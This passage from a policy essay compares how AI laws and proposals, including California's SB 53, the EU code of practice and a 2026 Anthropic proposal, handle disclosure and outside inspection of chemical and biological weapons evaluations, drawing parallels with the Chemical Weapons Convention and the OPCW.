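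SB 53 covers both chemical and biological weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with either, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form, so the law is about uplift. Most poisonings would fall well below the casualty threshold. The threshold is sensible for a law about catastrophes, but it means companies need not disclose much about the kind of attack that has been most common.

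Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, argues that none of these laws specifically addresses companies' evaluations of weapons risks. This is broadly true of the American laws, which let a company choose its own tests and publish a summary. It is less true of the European code, which requires signatories always to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to report their evaluations to the AI Office. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The AI Office also supervises a wide range of AI risks and has far less experience with chemical weapons than the OPCW.

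### Who should see the tests

Sofi wants developers to submit their evaluations of weapons risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them, under rules that cover the whole industry. He also wants formal channels between AI companies and institutions such as the OPCW. At the November 2025 conference, *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025) likewise called for proactive measures on AI under the CWC.

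As Sofi points out, the OPCW can't compel an AI company to submit its tests or consult it before releasing a model. But it doesn't directly compel chemical companies either. A British manufacturer fills in its declaration because British law makes it a crime not to. The main gap for AI is the lack of a similar national law, which a member state could pass without waiting for the treaty to change. The law could, for instance, require AI developers to file their chemical evaluations with the national authority that already collects declarations from chemical plants.

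Anthropic (2026) makes the most detailed proposal of any developer. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report every six months and report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic also suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign the best ones to companies at random so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

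Anthropic's proposal covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical weapons. Anthropic chose risks that it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible soon, and it expects the list to change. However, its own CB-1 threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons. A federal law based on the proposal could require less disclosure about chemical risks than California does now. Anthropic would also be helping to write the rules for its own inspection. The chemical industry helped write its inspection rules in the 1980s, which partly made the resulting system workable, but governments made the final decisions about its scope.

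Companies object that evaluations reveal trade secrets about how their models and safeguards work. Chemical companies raised the same concern about inspections, and the solutions would be similar. An evaluator could work on the company's premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take away conclusions instead of files. Anthropic's proposal forbids evaluators to disclose details such as a model's architecture or size but leaves them mostly free to publish their concerns. Secrecy is therefore a reason to limit the information inspectors take away, but a weak reason to refuse them access.

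*Hazardous information.* This objection is stronger, because a full record of a weapons evaluation may contain the model's most dangerous answers, and a body that collected such records from every company would be an obvious target for spies. The OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between its Council sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, including a sophisticated malware campaign. It would be safest for the expert body to hold only scores, methods and a list of known weaknesses in the safeguards, while the answers stayed at the company for inspectors to read. Even the list of weaknesses would need careful protection. The public version would have to be even less specific, so outsiders would depend on the inspectors' judgment.

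Negotiators worked on the CWC for more than a decade, and it took another four years after signing to enter into force. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by a year or less. If negotiations on an AI treaty began now, it would probably take effect several model generations too late to help with today's models. Domestic law can move much faster. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it. A government can therefore start with the developers in its own territory, though it would still need agreements with other countries to inspect models developed abroad.
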